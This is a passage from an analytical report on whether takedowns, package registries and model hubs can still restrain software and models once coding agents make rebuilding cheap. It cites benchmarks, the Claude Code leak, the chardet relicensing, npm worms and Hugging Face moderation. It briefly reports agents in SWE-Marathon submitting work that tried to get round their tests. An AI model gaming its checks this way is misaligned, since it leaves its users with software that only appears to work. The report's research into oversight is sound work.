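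This objection hardly matters for open-source software, since a person can give the agent the source code where the licence allows. When Yang, Lieret and colleagues let agents use the internet but told them not to cheat, their automated judges flagged Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 36 percent of programs, mostly for looking up the source. Outside a test, looking up the source is a sensible way to save money. The objection does matter for closed software, and the figures from these three benchmarks are best treated as a lower bound on the cost of rebuilding it.

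### Web products and copies of known services

Most of those programs have no accounts, no database shared by many users and no web pages. The products in *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) are much closer to the services used for oversight. Catasta wrote the benchmark for Replit, whose customers build software by giving requests to an agent, and Replit uses it to choose its models. Agents build 17 complete web products modelled on widely used software, working through 241 feature requests, or about 14 per product. The products are graded only at the end, when a second agent opens each one in a browser and follows its test plans as a user would (544 plans in total, or 32 per product).

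The three strongest of nine models passed up to 98 percent of the plans but delivered a fully working product in at most 65 percent of builds. These figures are compatible because a product with a 98 percent chance of passing each of 32 plans would pass all of them only about 52 percent of the time, if failures were independent.

Vals AI found the same pattern in a test that also has models build whole web applications from descriptions. In its *vibe code*, Claude Fable 5.2 has the top score, 83.52 percent, but no model consistently delivers applications that pass every test.

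No open-weight model built a fully working product in ViBench 2.0, so for now someone who wants to rebuild a service with little human help probably needs a model that a company hosts and can refuse to provide. This may change soon. Across three releases of one model family, the share of builds that worked the first time rose from 3 percent to 53 percent on the public products, while the cost per build fell by more than half.

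That improvement is larger than it looks, because failed attempts cost money too. If an attempt costs *a*, checking it costs *v*, and a share *p* of attempts succeed, the average cost of a working build is

(*a* + *v*)/*p*

At a success rate of 3 percent, a working product takes about 33 attempts on average. At 53 percent, it takes about 1.9, and each attempt costs less than half as much. Excluding the cost of checking, the cost of a working product fell by a factor of at least 35 over three releases. This calculation assumes that repeated attempts will eventually produce a working version of every product, but some may never work.

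The cost of checking each attempt, *v*, is close to zero in a benchmark because somebody has already written the tests. In practice it can be most of the total cost. *Design and Cross-Domain Evaluation of an Agent Execution Harness* (2026) reports an average cost of $10.47 per application over 24 builds in the first version of ViBench. At a success rate of 65 percent, and with free checking, a working application would cost about $16. If a person has to spend $200 worth of time testing each attempt, it would cost about $324. Both totals are illustrative, and ViBench 2.0's longer builds must cost more. The strongest models had nearly mastered the first version; by May 2026, according to Georgian's *Vibe Check*, Claude Opus 4.8 was passing 87.8 percent of its tasks.

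Five of the 20 tasks in *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) are to build clones of Slack, Stripe, Mastodon, Excel and Amazon's S3 storage service. The tasks require much more than a convincing web page. The Slack clone must run on three servers at once and keep working when one suddenly fails. The tests for the Stripe clone connect Stripe's own Python library to it. A clone that passes could serve existing customers' programs with very little change to them, although it still could not move money without banks and card companies.

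Desai and colleagues ran 13 combinations of model and harness five times on each task, and none succeeded in more than 30 percent of attempts. That figure covers all 20 tasks, including some on training models and optimising code, so it does not give the success rate for the clones. The models tested, of which Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were among the strongest, were also older than those in ViBench 2.0. The tasks would take a person an estimated 40 to 400 hours, and a single long attempt by an agent can cost hundreds of dollars.

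Using more tokens did not help much. When Desai and colleagues ranked the attempts at each task by the number of tokens used, the lowest fifth succeeded 11.3 percent of the time and the highest fifth 8.3 percent. Stuck agents tended to repeat themselves. The agent in the gotree case, by contrast, had both a large budget and tests that showed how far it had got. A large budget seems to help much less when the agent checks its own work badly, and nearly all the failures that Desai and colleagues examined involved weak checking.

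One Slack clone passed every check of its servers, but its registration window kept new users from reaching the chat. In 10.2 percent of attempts, the agent submitted work that included a clear effort to get round the tests, and the benchmark's defences caught every case that its audit found. A person who rebuilds a service without such defences may pay for software that only appears to work, which is another reason to budget for checking.

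### How one engineer rebuilt Next.js

Benchmarks mostly test agents working without human help, but in practice a skilled person can guide the agent, as in the rebuild of Next.js that Faulkner describes. Next.js is a framework, ready-made code that programmers use to build websites. Its tools suit some hosting companies better than others, and Cloudflare, where Faulkner works, wanted Next.js sites to run easily on its servers. Cloudflare had tried to write a replacement once before and failed.

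Faulkner first spent a couple of hours with Claude planning what to build and in what order. He then gave the agent one small task at a time. The agent wrote the code and tests for it. If the tests passed, the code was added to the codebase. If they failed, the agent got the error messages and tried again. Other agents reviewed the changes and addressed the review comments.

The first code for the new framework, vinext, was committed on 13 February 2026, and by that evening its basic parts could produce web pages. By the next afternoon, vinext could display 10 of the 11 sections of a demonstration site. On the third day, it could put working sites on Cloudflare's servers. Unusual cases took up the rest of the week, by the end of which vinext covered 94 percent of the Next.js interface, according to Cloudflare's own count. The project took more than 800 sessions with the agent.

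Faulkner names four conditions and thinks the project would have gone much worse if any one had been missing. Next.js has extensive documentation, which also appears widely in the models' training data. It has thousands of public tests, many of which the team could adapt. Vite, an existing build tool, did much of the difficult work. And the newest models could keep track of a project of this size, which he doubts was possible a few months earlier.

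The third condition makes the achievement narrower than the post's title suggests. To rebuild Next.js, Faulkner's team wrote new code between an interface that programmers knew and a build tool that already worked. The component that handles a major feature of React, the library underneath Next.js, also existed already, so the team did not write it.

The $1,100 in fees also excludes Faulkner's time. He writes that the agent sometimes produced code that looked right but did not behave like Next.js, and that he regularly had to redirect it. He made all the decisions about structure and priorities. At the illustrative wage of $4,000 a week, his time cost more than three times as much as the tokens, bringing the total to about $5,100. Someone without his experience might have spent the same on tokens and built much less.

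The launch version was experimental. It could not yet prepare fixed pages in advance, a standard feature of Next.js, and had not handled heavy traffic, although one US government site, CIO.gov, was already using it in a beta version. Desai and colleagues later made the same job one of their tasks. To complete it, a rebuild must pass all 370 browser tests, which is a stricter standard than covering 94 percent of an interface.

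### Keeping the rebuild working

A finished copy needs further work as the original gains features, attackers find flaws, and users ask for changes. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) tested agents that learned of new requirements over time. Depending on the model, the first version was usable in 64 to 80 percent of runs, but no model's first version met the final requirements in more than 3.3 percent. In 19 of 91 cases where an agent successfully made an individual repair, another stated requirement was still unmet, either because it had never worked or because later edits had broken it.

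*FlowCheck* (2026) found the same kind of problem on a small scale. Three coding systems each built four web applications, then added a feature, reorganised the code and modified a feature. The researchers counted 23 distinct failures, with at least one in every application and at least one from every system. Two of the systems ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V3, both now well behind the best models, so the count of failures is probably out of date.

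Newer models still struggle with large, unfamiliar systems. The company Specific Labs licensed private code from businesses and asked agents to make changes to it, such as correcting bills, calculating taxes and moving customers from one system to another. *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports that the top model, Claude Fable 5.1, succeeded 38.8 percent of the time. The models can't have memorised this code, so the test usefully complements the rebuilding benchmarks. But it has only ten tasks, and they depend on each company's own rules, which someone rebuilding software from scratch would not have to learn.

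Security is a particular worry for a service open to the public. *SWE-WebDevBench* evaluated six AI app builders, and none scored above 65 percent for security, against a target of 90 percent. The lowest score for handling several users at once was 6 percent. The sample was small, with three kinds of application, and the paper recommends repeating the study on a larger scale. Such weaknesses might be tolerable in a private tool for ten colleagues, but not in a package registry, because attackers would use it to reach everyone who installs from it.

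Upkeep can easily cost more than the original build. Suppose vinext needs half a day of an engineer's time each week to follow changes in Next.js and fix flaws. If the engineer costs $4,000 a week, upkeep comes to $20,800 a year, about four times the estimated cost of the build. Agents may reduce the half day assumed here, but the work continues for as long as people rely on the copy.

How long the rebuilt software will be used matters a great deal when judging an oversight lever. Cheap code helps someone who needs a blocked program for one afternoon much more than someone who wants to run a public alternative for years. The first can rebuild the program and throw it away without paying for upkeep, while the second has to find the money and people to keep it running.

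### A checklist for an estimate

Before estimating the cost of a rebuild, an analyst should check whether a free program already does the job. If none does, the estimate depends mostly on the answers to five questions.

| Question | Effect on the cost |
|---|---|
| Is there a complete specification? | With one, agents can often build a small component for a few dollars. Without one, somebody has to work out what the software should do. |
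| Is there a test suite? | The agent can find its own mistakes, and people spend less time checking. |
| Can the agent run the original? | It can fill gaps in the documentation. A person who has lost their account may no longer have this option. |
| Is there a base to build on? | An existing tool or library can supply the hardest parts, as Vite did for vinext. |
| Who will maintain the result, and for how long? | For anything that lasts, this may cost more than the build. |

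The estimated cost of replacing the same service can differ between users. A large company may have its own tests for a supplier's product, engineers to guide AI agents and access to the best hosted models. A user expelled from the service may have only the public manual and an open-weight model.

With an upkeep cost of *u* a week for *t* weeks, the full estimate for the code is

(*a* + *v*)/*p* + *ut*

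In another illustrative case, each attempt to rebuild a web service costs $300, checking it costs $1,000, and half the attempts succeed. A working build therefore costs $2,600 on average. A year of upkeep at $400 a week brings the total to $23,400. If attempts became ten times cheaper and nothing else changed, the total would fall by only about 2 percent. For a service that has to last, larger savings would have to come from agents that can take over the upkeep.

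## Code hosts and package registries

### How a copyright notice reaches copies

A company that finds its code posted on GitHub without permission can usually get it removed without going to court. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law, protects hosting companies from liability for what their users upload if they act on copyright owners' complaints. Hosts have good reason to comply, because without that protection a single infringement could cost them up to $150,000 in damages.

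Under GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy*, a copyright owner who wants code taken down must identify the work and the copies, and swear to the claim under penalty of perjury. GitHub checks that the notice is complete but doesn't judge whether it is right. If the complaint covers a whole repository (a project and its history), GitHub disables it quickly. If it covers only some of the files, the user gets about one business day to delete them. A user who disagrees can send a counter-notice, and GitHub then restores the project unless the owner shows within 10 to 14 days that it has filed a lawsuit. Users contested or owners withdrew only 41 of the more than 2,000 notices that GitHub processed in 2024, according to TorrentFreak's *DMCA Notices Took Down 31,151 GitHub Projects Last Year*.

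GitHub users can "fork" a repository, or copy it within GitHub, and GitHub records which repositories descend from which. When GitHub disables a parent repository over a copyright complaint, it leaves the forks up, because their owners may have changed the code or may have a right to use it. To have the forks disabled too, the copyright owner normally has to name each one. If the network of parent and forks contains more than a hundred repositories, the owner can instead swear that they have reviewed a representative number of forks and believe that all or most of the forks infringe. GitHub may then disable the whole network.

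A single notice can therefore remove thousands of repositories. In 2025, 2,661 notices took down 47,228 repositories, nearly half of them in August and November. TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims* attributes the high totals in those months to a few bulk complaints against projects with many forks. But the network only includes forks made on GitHub. If someone downloads the code and uploads it as a new project, the owner has to find that copy separately, and GitHub can't remove copies on laptops or other hosts.

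GitHub also chooses to handle some claims much more slowly and carefully. When someone claims that a program circumvents copy protection, lawyers and engineers review the case, and the code stays up if they can't decide. GitHub received 645 of these claims in 2025, up from 63 in 2020. It may now feel freer to side with developers on ordinary notices too, although the notice procedure has not changed. In March 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled in Cox v. Sony that service providers are not automatically liable for their users' infringement, and GitHub welcomed the decision in its *Developer policy update*.

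### The Claude Code leak

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic published a routine update of Claude Code, its coding agent, to the npm registry and accidentally included a file meant for internal debugging. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reported that the file pointed to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage that held the program's full source code, nearly 2,000 files and 500,000 lines. Anthropic called it "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". The leak exposed the harness through which the Claude models write and run code, but not the models themselves.

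An early version of Claude Code had also exposed its source in February 2025, according to Fortune (2026), and Anthropic withdrew that version. The following month, GitHub removed a network of 438 repositories in response to one of Anthropic's copyright notices, which GitHub (2025) published.

In 2026 the code spread much further. Anthropic deleted the faulty release from npm, but people had copied the source to GitHub within hours. By early the next day, a post on X linking to the code had more than 29 million views, according to the Guardian report excerpted in HKU's *Claude's code* (2026).

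Late on the day of the leak, Anthropic sent GitHub a notice that named one repository and nearly 100 of its forks. It also alleged that all or most of the forks infringed, so GitHub disabled the entire network of about 8,100 repositories. That is about a sixth of the number GitHub took down in all of 2025. Many of the 8,100 contained no leaked code. They were forks of a public repository that Anthropic itself maintains so that people can report and fix bugs, as Ars Technica's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks* explains. Their owners complained loudly, and Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said that the wide takedown was an accident, according to TechDefused's *Anthropic accidentally triggered GitHub takedowns*. Anthropic then withdrew most of the claim, leaving one repository and 96 forks, as PCMag's *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns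 to Scrub Claude Code Leak* reported. (Some later accounts mention 8,100 notices. There was one notice, which GitHub applied to 8,100 repositories.)

The takedown quickly reached a huge number of copies, but it was poorly targeted. Listing forks individually is more accurate, but people can create new ones faster than a lawyer can list them.

Meanwhile, a Korean developer, Sigrid Jin, was rewriting the program. In the project's description, *Rewriting Project Claw Code*, Jin (2026) describes waking at 4 a.m. to news of the leak. Jin's girlfriend worried that just having the code could bring legal action, so Jin used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to port the core features to Python before sunrise. The port, claw-code, gained 50,000 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) within two hours of publication. The stars measure interest more than use, since this first version could do very little. The Python files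 listed in the description mostly catalogue the original's commands and tools, and Jin acknowledged that the port was "not yet a complete one-to-one replacement".

Other agents later produced a much fuller version in Rust. According to UltraWorkers' *Claw Code*, even that version needs an API key from Anthropic, OpenAI or another model provider. The harness is of little use without a model, and a company that hosts one can still refuse to serve the harness's users.

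The leak spread through thousands of exact copies, which people made without coding agents and would have made ten years ago. Within a day, coding agents had also produced a version that a notice against exact copies didn't cover. That version, claw-code, was still on GitHub at the end of April.

### What a rewriter may copy

Copyright protects the way a programmer expressed an idea, but not the idea itself, so anyone may write a coding agent that does what Claude Code does. The hard cases involve elements more specific than the general idea but more general than a line of code, such as how a program divides its work into parts. A US appeals court set out a method for these cases in Computer Associates v. Altai (1992). A judge splits the program into levels of abstraction, sets aside whatever is an idea, a practical necessity or in the public domain, and compares what is left with the program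 alleged to copy it.

The facts of that case are close to those of 2026. Altai learned that one of its programmers had copied a rival's code into its product. It then assigned programmers who had not worked on the copied version to rewrite the program from a description, and the court found that the new version did not infringe.

Altai was using a form of clean-room practice. One team studies the original and writes a specification, and a second team, which never sees the original, writes new code from that specification. *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation* (Willison, 2026) gives the example of Compaq, which reproduced the behaviour of the IBM PC's built-in software this way in 1982. The work used to take several teams weeks or months, and agents can do a version of it in hours. The law doesn't require a clean room, but using one is good evidence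 that any similarity arose without copying.

The law has been more lenient about copying interfaces. Google copied about 11,500 lines of declarations from the Java language for its Android system so that programmers could keep using commands they knew, and it wrote its own code to carry out those commands. In Google v. Oracle (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that this was fair use because it let programmers "put their accrued talents to work in a new and transformative program". The Court assumed, without deciding, that copyright covers interfaces. The ruling helps anyone who wants existing programs to work with a replacement, such as vinext. It offers much less protection to someone who also copies the internal design.

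Claw-code's legal position is uncertain. In *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*, Jenkins (2026) doubts that it is independent enough and thinks it may be an adaptation of Claude Code, which only Anthropic could authorise. Jin calls it a "clean-room" rewrite but also describes studying the exposed code first, which a clean room is supposed to prevent. However, the project's makers say that independent audits found none of Anthropic's source in it, and a partial port to another language may have taken mostly ideas. No court had compared the two programs when Jenkins wrote.

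If Anthropic did send a takedown notice against claw-code, GitHub would probably disable the project first, since it leaves the two parties to settle the merits of the claim. Jin could then send a counter-notice, and Anthropic would have to sue within two weeks to stop the project from returning. Keeping a rewrite offline would thus take a lawsuit rather than a cheap administrative procedure. The notice would still keep the project offline for a while. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice* warns that knowingly making a false claim in a notice can lead to damages.

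A lawsuit would also raise the question of who wrote Claude Code. Jenkins cites a report that Claude Code wrote about 90 percent of its own code, and US courts have refused copyright to works that a machine made alone. O'Reilly's *Who Owns the Code Claude Wrote* discusses whether a company can send a takedown notice for such code. Anthropic's engineers surely directed and edited much of the work, which may be enough for copyright. But agents now write a large share of new software, and if courts require extensive human authorship, copyright takedowns could stop working for much of it, even against exact copies.

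### The chardet dispute

A few weeks before the leak, programmers were arguing about AI rewrites because of chardet, a Python library that detects which character set a text uses. Mark Pilgrim wrote it in 2006 and released it under the LGPL, a "copyleft" licence that requires anyone who distributes a modified version to use the same licence. Dan Blanchard, who had maintained chardet for more than a decade, wanted a more permissive licence, partly because the LGPL kept it out of Python's standard library. Under his direction, Claude wrote version 7.0.0 from scratch, and in early March 2026 he released it under the permissive MIT licence.

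Pilgrim, who had left public internet life in 2011, came back to object. He argued that a rewrite by someone with "ample exposure" to the original was still a modified version, and that adding "a fancy code generator" gave the maintainers no new rights.

Blanchard conceded that he had not kept the separation a clean room needs. He argued that separation is only a way to ensure the new code is independent, and that he could measure independence directly. He had started in an empty repository and told Claude not to base anything on LGPL code. A plagiarism detector measured at most 1.29 percent similarity between version 7.0.0 and the release before it, whereas other pairs of versions scored roughly 80 to 93 percent.

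*The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026) explains why a low score may not settle the matter. If a model translated chardet into Lisp, a very different language, a detector would find little in common between the two versions, yet most people would agree that the Lisp version derived from the original. A user can also easily ask a model to write in a different style. But when a detector finds nothing, the objector has to identify what was copied. Richard Fontana, who helped write the current version of the LGPL, saw no basis for requiring that licence because, as far as he knew, nobody had identified any protected material that survived in chardet 7.0.0. *The Chardet Controversy*, by the open-source lawyer Meeker, concludes that Fontana is probably right about the copyright.

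Chardet's source was very likely in Claude's training data, so Claude could have copied from it despite starting with an empty repository, and nobody could check whether it had. Willison also found that Claude had looked at one file from the old code, a list of character sets, during the work. A human clean-room programmer can testify to never having read the original, but nobody can credibly say that of a model trained on most public code. Defenders of AI rewrites reply that copyright concerns what ends up in the new program, and that people who have read a lot of code may write new programs too. Opponents answer that a programmer who had memorised the original could not lead a clean-room team either.

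Both arguments are reasonable, and the answer may vary by program. If a model reproduces distinctive passages that the task did not require, a court can compare them with the original. But training on the original seems a weak reason to call the result a copy when the model reproduces only the program's behaviour. The issue mostly does not arise for closed software that never leaked, because the model is unlikely to have seen the source.

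Blanchard's rewrite also kept the old package name. Corbet thought Blanchard would have attracted much less anger by publishing the same code under another name, such as "detectchar". ShiftMag's *License Laundering and the Death of Clean Room* argues that the value lay in the name, which thousands of projects already listed among their dependencies. A project that accepts new versions automatically would start using the rewrite without anyone deciding to. Claw-code lacked this advantage on crates.io, the registry for Rust, where the package called "claw-code" is an abandoned stub and people who install it get the wrong program. Only PyPI can decide who publishes under the name "chardet", even though agents can write a new version of the software in days.

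### What registries can do

npm and PyPI can withdraw a release, suspend an account, or transfer a name to someone else. PyPI can also quarantine a project, which hides it from installation tools while staff investigate. Both have tightened the rules for publishing as well. PyPI has required two-factor authentication, a second proof of identity besides the password, from everyone who manages a project since January 2024. Both also support proof of origin, a signed record of which repository and which automated build process produced a release.

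| Measure | What it achieves | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a release | Stops new downloads | Copies already installed or stored elsewhere |
| Suspending an account | Stops its uploads | Uploads from new or stolen accounts |
| Two-factor authentication | Makes a stolen password useless by itself | Stolen access tokens, some phishing |
| Proof of origin | Lets users detect a release built somewhere else | Malicious code that enters the project's own build process |

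Removing a package from a registry can itself do damage. In March 2016 a programmer in a dispute over a package name withdrew all his packages from npm, including left-pad, eleven lines of code that add spaces to the start of text. Thousands of projects depended on it, mostly without their developers knowing, and their builds failed until npm restored it a few hours later. npm then restricted authors' right to withdraw packages that others use.

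### How fast removal works against a worm

In September 2025 a self-spreading program called Shai-Hulud got into npm. When someone installed an infected package, the worm searched the machine for passwords and access tokens. If it found an npm publishing token, it used it to release infected versions of that person's other packages. GitHub, which runs npm, removed more than 500 packages and blocked new uploads that showed signs of the worm.

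This is the kind of threat a registry is best placed to stop, because the worm reached new victims through npm. Removing the infected releases and blocking new ones cut off its main route. Rewriting the worm with an agent would help an attacker get past a filter that recognises the old code, but the new version would still need npm to spread.

Removing a malicious release doesn't undo the harm it did while it was available. A week before the worm, attackers tricked a package maintainer into giving up his login and published malicious versions of 18 packages, which together had more than 2 billion downloads a week. The malicious versions were up for only about two hours, yet the security company Wiz estimated that the malicious code reached one in ten cloud environments. At the average rate, those packages get about 24 million downloads in two hours. Most would have been older, clean versions,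 but even 1% would be 240,000 malicious downloads.

After the September attacks, GitHub announced that npm would phase out long-lived tokens, require two-factor authentication for publishing by hand, and encourage projects to publish through a verified build process. A second version of the worm arrived in November, before npm had revoked the old tokens. It infected nearly 800 packages and posted stolen secrets in more than 25,000 GitHub repositories. The new controls gave no protection until GitHub enforced them, and enforcement was slow because so many legitimate projects still relied on the old tokens.

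Attackers kept finding other ways to deliver malicious code as ordinary updates to packages that people already trusted. *Vibenix* (Monis, Schwaighofer and colleagues, 2026) describes how someone took over a maintainer's account for Axios, a JavaScript library, and published versions that gave attackers remote control of the machines that installed them. Cesarano and Monperrus note that the LiteLLM attackers got in through a compromised component in the project's own build process.

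Users can give the registry more time to catch malicious releases by waiting before they install new versions. In September 2025 pnpm, a popular installation tool for JavaScript, added a setting that ignores releases until they reach a chosen age. A one-day wait would have protected users from the two-hour attack. Waiting works only if other people or automated scanners examine the release in the meantime. It also delays urgent security fixes, so a sensible rule needs exceptions.

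### Packages that models invent

Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. If the name is available, an attacker can publish a package under it and wait for people to install it. In a study presented in 2025, Joseph Spracklen and colleagues measured how often this happens, using 576,000 code samples generated by 16 models. The commercial models invented at least 5.2 percent of the packages they named, and the open-weight models 21.7 percent. Altogether, the models invented more than 205,000 different names.

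When the researchers repeated prompts that had produced invented package names, 43 percent of those names came up in all ten repetitions. An attacker can therefore predict which names are worth registering, but a registry could run the same prompts and reserve the most common ones. The security researcher Bar Lanyado had already shown that people act on these recommendations. He registered one invented name with an empty, harmless package, and it had more than 30,000 downloads in three months.

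The models in both studies are now two or more generations old. Today's agents can try to install a package and find out at once if the name doesn't exist, and tools such as YUL check the registry before accepting a dependency. Invented package names are therefore probably a much smaller problem than those percentages suggest. But these checks only establish that a package exists. Once an attacker has registered the name, the package installs without an error, so someone still has to judge whether to trust it.

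### More submissions and automated packaging

According to OpenSSF, PyPI gained about 356 new packages a day in 2025 and nearly 900 a day in 2026. If a person needed ten minutes to check each one, the 2025 rate would keep between seven and eight people busy full time, seven days a week, and the 2026 rate about 19. PyPI has far fewer reviewers than that, so it publishes packages first and removes harmful ones later. In March 2024, well before the recent growth, it had to stop accepting new users and new projects for about ten hours while it dealt with a wave of malicious uploads. Such a pause works, but it also delays legitimate projects.

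The attacks on LiteLLM and Axios came in new versions of existing packages, so hiring 19 reviewers for new packages would not have caught them. Registries have to rely mostly on automated scanning, and AI can help with that. The growth in submissions seriously strains registries, but it is hard to say how much less safe it has made them without data on how long malicious packages stay up.

AI also reduces the work of distributing someone else's software through a second channel. Nix is a packaging system that builds each program from an exact list of inputs and, during the build, blocks network access to anything not on the list. Writing these lists by hand is tedious. Monis and colleagues built Vibenix, an agent that drafts a list, tries to build the program, and revises the list based on the error messages until the build works.

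Vibenix produced a package that built in 95.3 percent of 466 packaging tasks, compared with 5.6 percent for an earlier tool that made only one attempt. Vibenix used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model that is now more than a year old. But in a manual check of 100 packages, only 47 percent of those that built worked correctly. A further round, in which the agent tested and improved its own results, added 35 percentage points. Vibenix also repaired existing packages in 87.6 percent of cases. Repair matters more for a lasting alternative, because packages need attention whenever the software inside them changes.

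Automated packaging makes it easier to keep a program available after one registry drops it. But Nix packages are only partly independent of other hosts, because they often fetch their source code from GitHub. Monis and colleagues print an example that does this. If GitHub removed that project, anyone without a stored copy would have trouble building it. Automated packaging can also strengthen oversight. Nix requires each package to list everything used to build it, so an investigator can find out exactly which programs contain a bad component, which ordinary build systems often obscure.

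### Functions without a name

Removing code from a registry is least effective when the code is small. If npm withdrew left-pad today, an agent could rewrite its eleven lines almost immediately. It could do the same for many functions of a few hundred lines, given a clear description and some tests. A registry takedown would therefore do almost nothing to help a court or government keep such a function out of circulation. Removal is more effective for larger components, which take more work to rebuild and need someone to maintain them.

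Twist and Zhang found that agents rarely added new dependencies to existing projects, but nobody has good figures on how many functions agents write themselves that a person would once have imported. Those functions would be hard to count because they lack the package names and versions that let Cesarano and Monperrus trace the packages behind their 48 AI projects.

A package's name matters most when something goes wrong. In December 2021 researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, a component that a great many Java programs use to log their activity. Companies spent weeks finding every copy, but they could scan for the affected versions, and a fixed release was available to everyone. Suppose instead that a popular model tends to make the same mistake when it writes code to unpack compressed files, and that 10,000 projects contain the flawed code. The functions have different names and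 wording. No registry can withdraw them, no warning can list the affected versions, and many of the owners may not know that they have such a function.

Writing code locally instead of installing a shared package also has a security benefit. A worm can't spread through a package that nobody installs, and an attacker who takes over one maintainer's account can't change a function that 10,000 projects have each written separately. Local code is probably safer for something like left-pad, which hardly ever needs a fix. But flaws in encryption code, or in code that reads files from strangers, turn up for years after release, so being able to fix everyone's copy at once is very valuable.

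Projects could recover some of the traceability that a package name provided by recording which model wrote each function, when, and from what instructions. If someone later found that a model made a particular mistake, project owners could at least search their records for code that might contain it. They would still have to fix each copy themselves, and the registry could not check whether they had.

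## Model hubs

Coding agents can't write a model's weights, so people who lose access to a model usually look for another copy instead of making their own. How effectively a hub can restrict access to a model therefore depends mostly on how many copies exist elsewhere and on who can find and run them.

### What a hub can do

The most drastic measure a hub can take is to delete a model. It can also leave the model's files up but hide them from search results, or put them behind a gate that requires visitors to tick a box or submit an application that a person reads. The model's maker can attach a licence that forbids certain uses. Scanners check uploaded files for malicious code, and labels warn visitors about what the scanners found or what the model produces.

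Hugging Face has further power because it also runs models. Its Spaces are small web applications, many of them free, that run on its machines and let visitors use a model in the browser. When Hugging Face shuts down a Space, everyone who relied on it loses access at once, whereas deleting a model, like withdrawing a package, only prevents new downloads.

The milder measures have limits too. An application for access leaves a record of who asked for a model, but the hub can't see what they do with it afterwards. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) calls usage terms "effectively unenforceable" for an open-weight model. A warning label can also make a tool easier to search for.

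### Why a model is harder to judge than a picture

In the summer of 2022 a Swiss researcher trained a language model on posts from a notoriously hateful section of the forum 4chan, let it post there more than 30,000 times, and uploaded it to Hugging Face. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) describes the company's response. Hugging Face had no content policy for such a case. After three days its chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote that he didn't support the experiment, but that the model could stay if the researcher added warnings and disabled the browser demo and one-click deployment. Staff later decided to block access completely, and one user objected that "a model is a tool".

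Much of the difficulty in moderating models is that their harm depends on how people use them. A moderator can judge a picture by looking at it, but has to judge an image generator by guessing what thousands of strangers will ask of it. A language model that produces hateful text could be used for a harassment campaign or for research on detecting hate speech. A model is also content, because it can memorise and reproduce parts of its training data. The file may therefore hold copyrighted or illegal material that nobody would notice by opening it.

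GitHub had already faced a similar problem with ordinary code. In March 2021 it removed a program that demonstrated an attack on Microsoft's email servers, and security researchers protested because they use such programs to test defences. GitHub then adopted a policy that allows this kind of code but lets the company intervene when an ongoing attack relies on its servers. Gorwa and Veale also examined GitHub's handling of deepfake software, and Civitai's handling of sexual images and copyright complaints. They describe licences, access restrictions, automated moderation and open discussion of policy as important but limited.

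That account is now out of date. Hugging Face's current policy bans sexual content made without explicit consent, any sexual content involving minors, and models designed to break into systems or write malicious code. Civitai has banned models of real people since May 2025. In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion and promised to keep it open to every model builder.

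Applying the policy is still hard. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July the hub held more than 6,500 models whose tags indicate that their safeguards had been removed. In early October, Hugging Face took down one whose name advertised it for offensive cyberattacks. A month later, the hub still hosted a model by the same creator with a similar name that left out the mention of cyberattacks. Visitors must accept conditions to access it. The company didn't answer questions about why it had removed one model and left others.

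Hugging Face seems to be judging these models by their stated purpose. This standard is easy to apply and leaves unrestricted models available to people who want them for legitimate research, but it reveals little about what a model can do. Testing would reveal more, but at an illustrative $20 a model, testing 6,500 models would cost $130,000 and testing all 3 million on the hub would cost $60 million, so the company would have to choose which ones to test. Test results still wouldn't settle whether a model that answers everything belongs on a hub. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how safeguards can be removed, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn".

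### The AI Forensics study

Hugging Face's rule on sexual images is much clearer, and in June 2026 the European non-profit AI Forensics tested how well it worked in practice. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) covered the nine models behind the image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face ranked highest. Each model was given an AI-generated picture of a woman and one plain request to undress her, and seven complied.

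They also had a language model read the source code of nearly 500 popular Spaces. Only 3 percent checked the images they produced, and none checked the user's request or photograph. This method could miss a filter built into the model, but the results for the nine models suggest such filters were rare.

The researchers ran their own image-editing Spaces for a week to find out what people ask for. They logged each request and returned an error message instead of an image. Of 1,081 distinct requests, 73 percent were sexual, and 83 percent of those (about 650) were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture. Around 50 targeted a minor. Only 3.6 percent of requests involved recognisable people.

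Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73 percent a lower bound because they hadn't advertised their Spaces for adult use. It could just as easily be too high, because everyone got an error, and people who wanted something that other services refuse had more reason to reword the request and try again. A few Spaces in one week also can't establish a rate for the 1.5 million on the platform. The finding that hardly any Spaces had safeguards is much better supported.

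Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in safeguards among some developers and said it was working on the problem. It also said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform would not be technically possible. Senator Maggie Hassan included both statements in a letter of 30 July, which cites WIRED's reporting and was published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress. She asked whether the company had ever tried such filtering or scanning, and how many tools it had removed.

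The technical objection is plausible, because each Space runs code that its author wrote and a filter that suits one may not fit another. But a hub can test an application without reading every request to it. An August update to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes a prototype that does this and automatically found Spaces capable of producing such images. Hugging Face could run a similar test before it promotes a Space and again whenever the code changes. Before relying on the results, it would need to know how many harmless Spaces the test wrongly flags.

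### What happened after Civitai's ban

Much of the trade in AI models that generate images of real people involves LoRAs, small files of extra parameters that adapt an existing image generator to a particular person, object or style. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) examined model variants on Civitai and Hugging Face and found that many broke the hubs' terms. According to a summary by Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute, 96 percent of the deepfake models targeted women.

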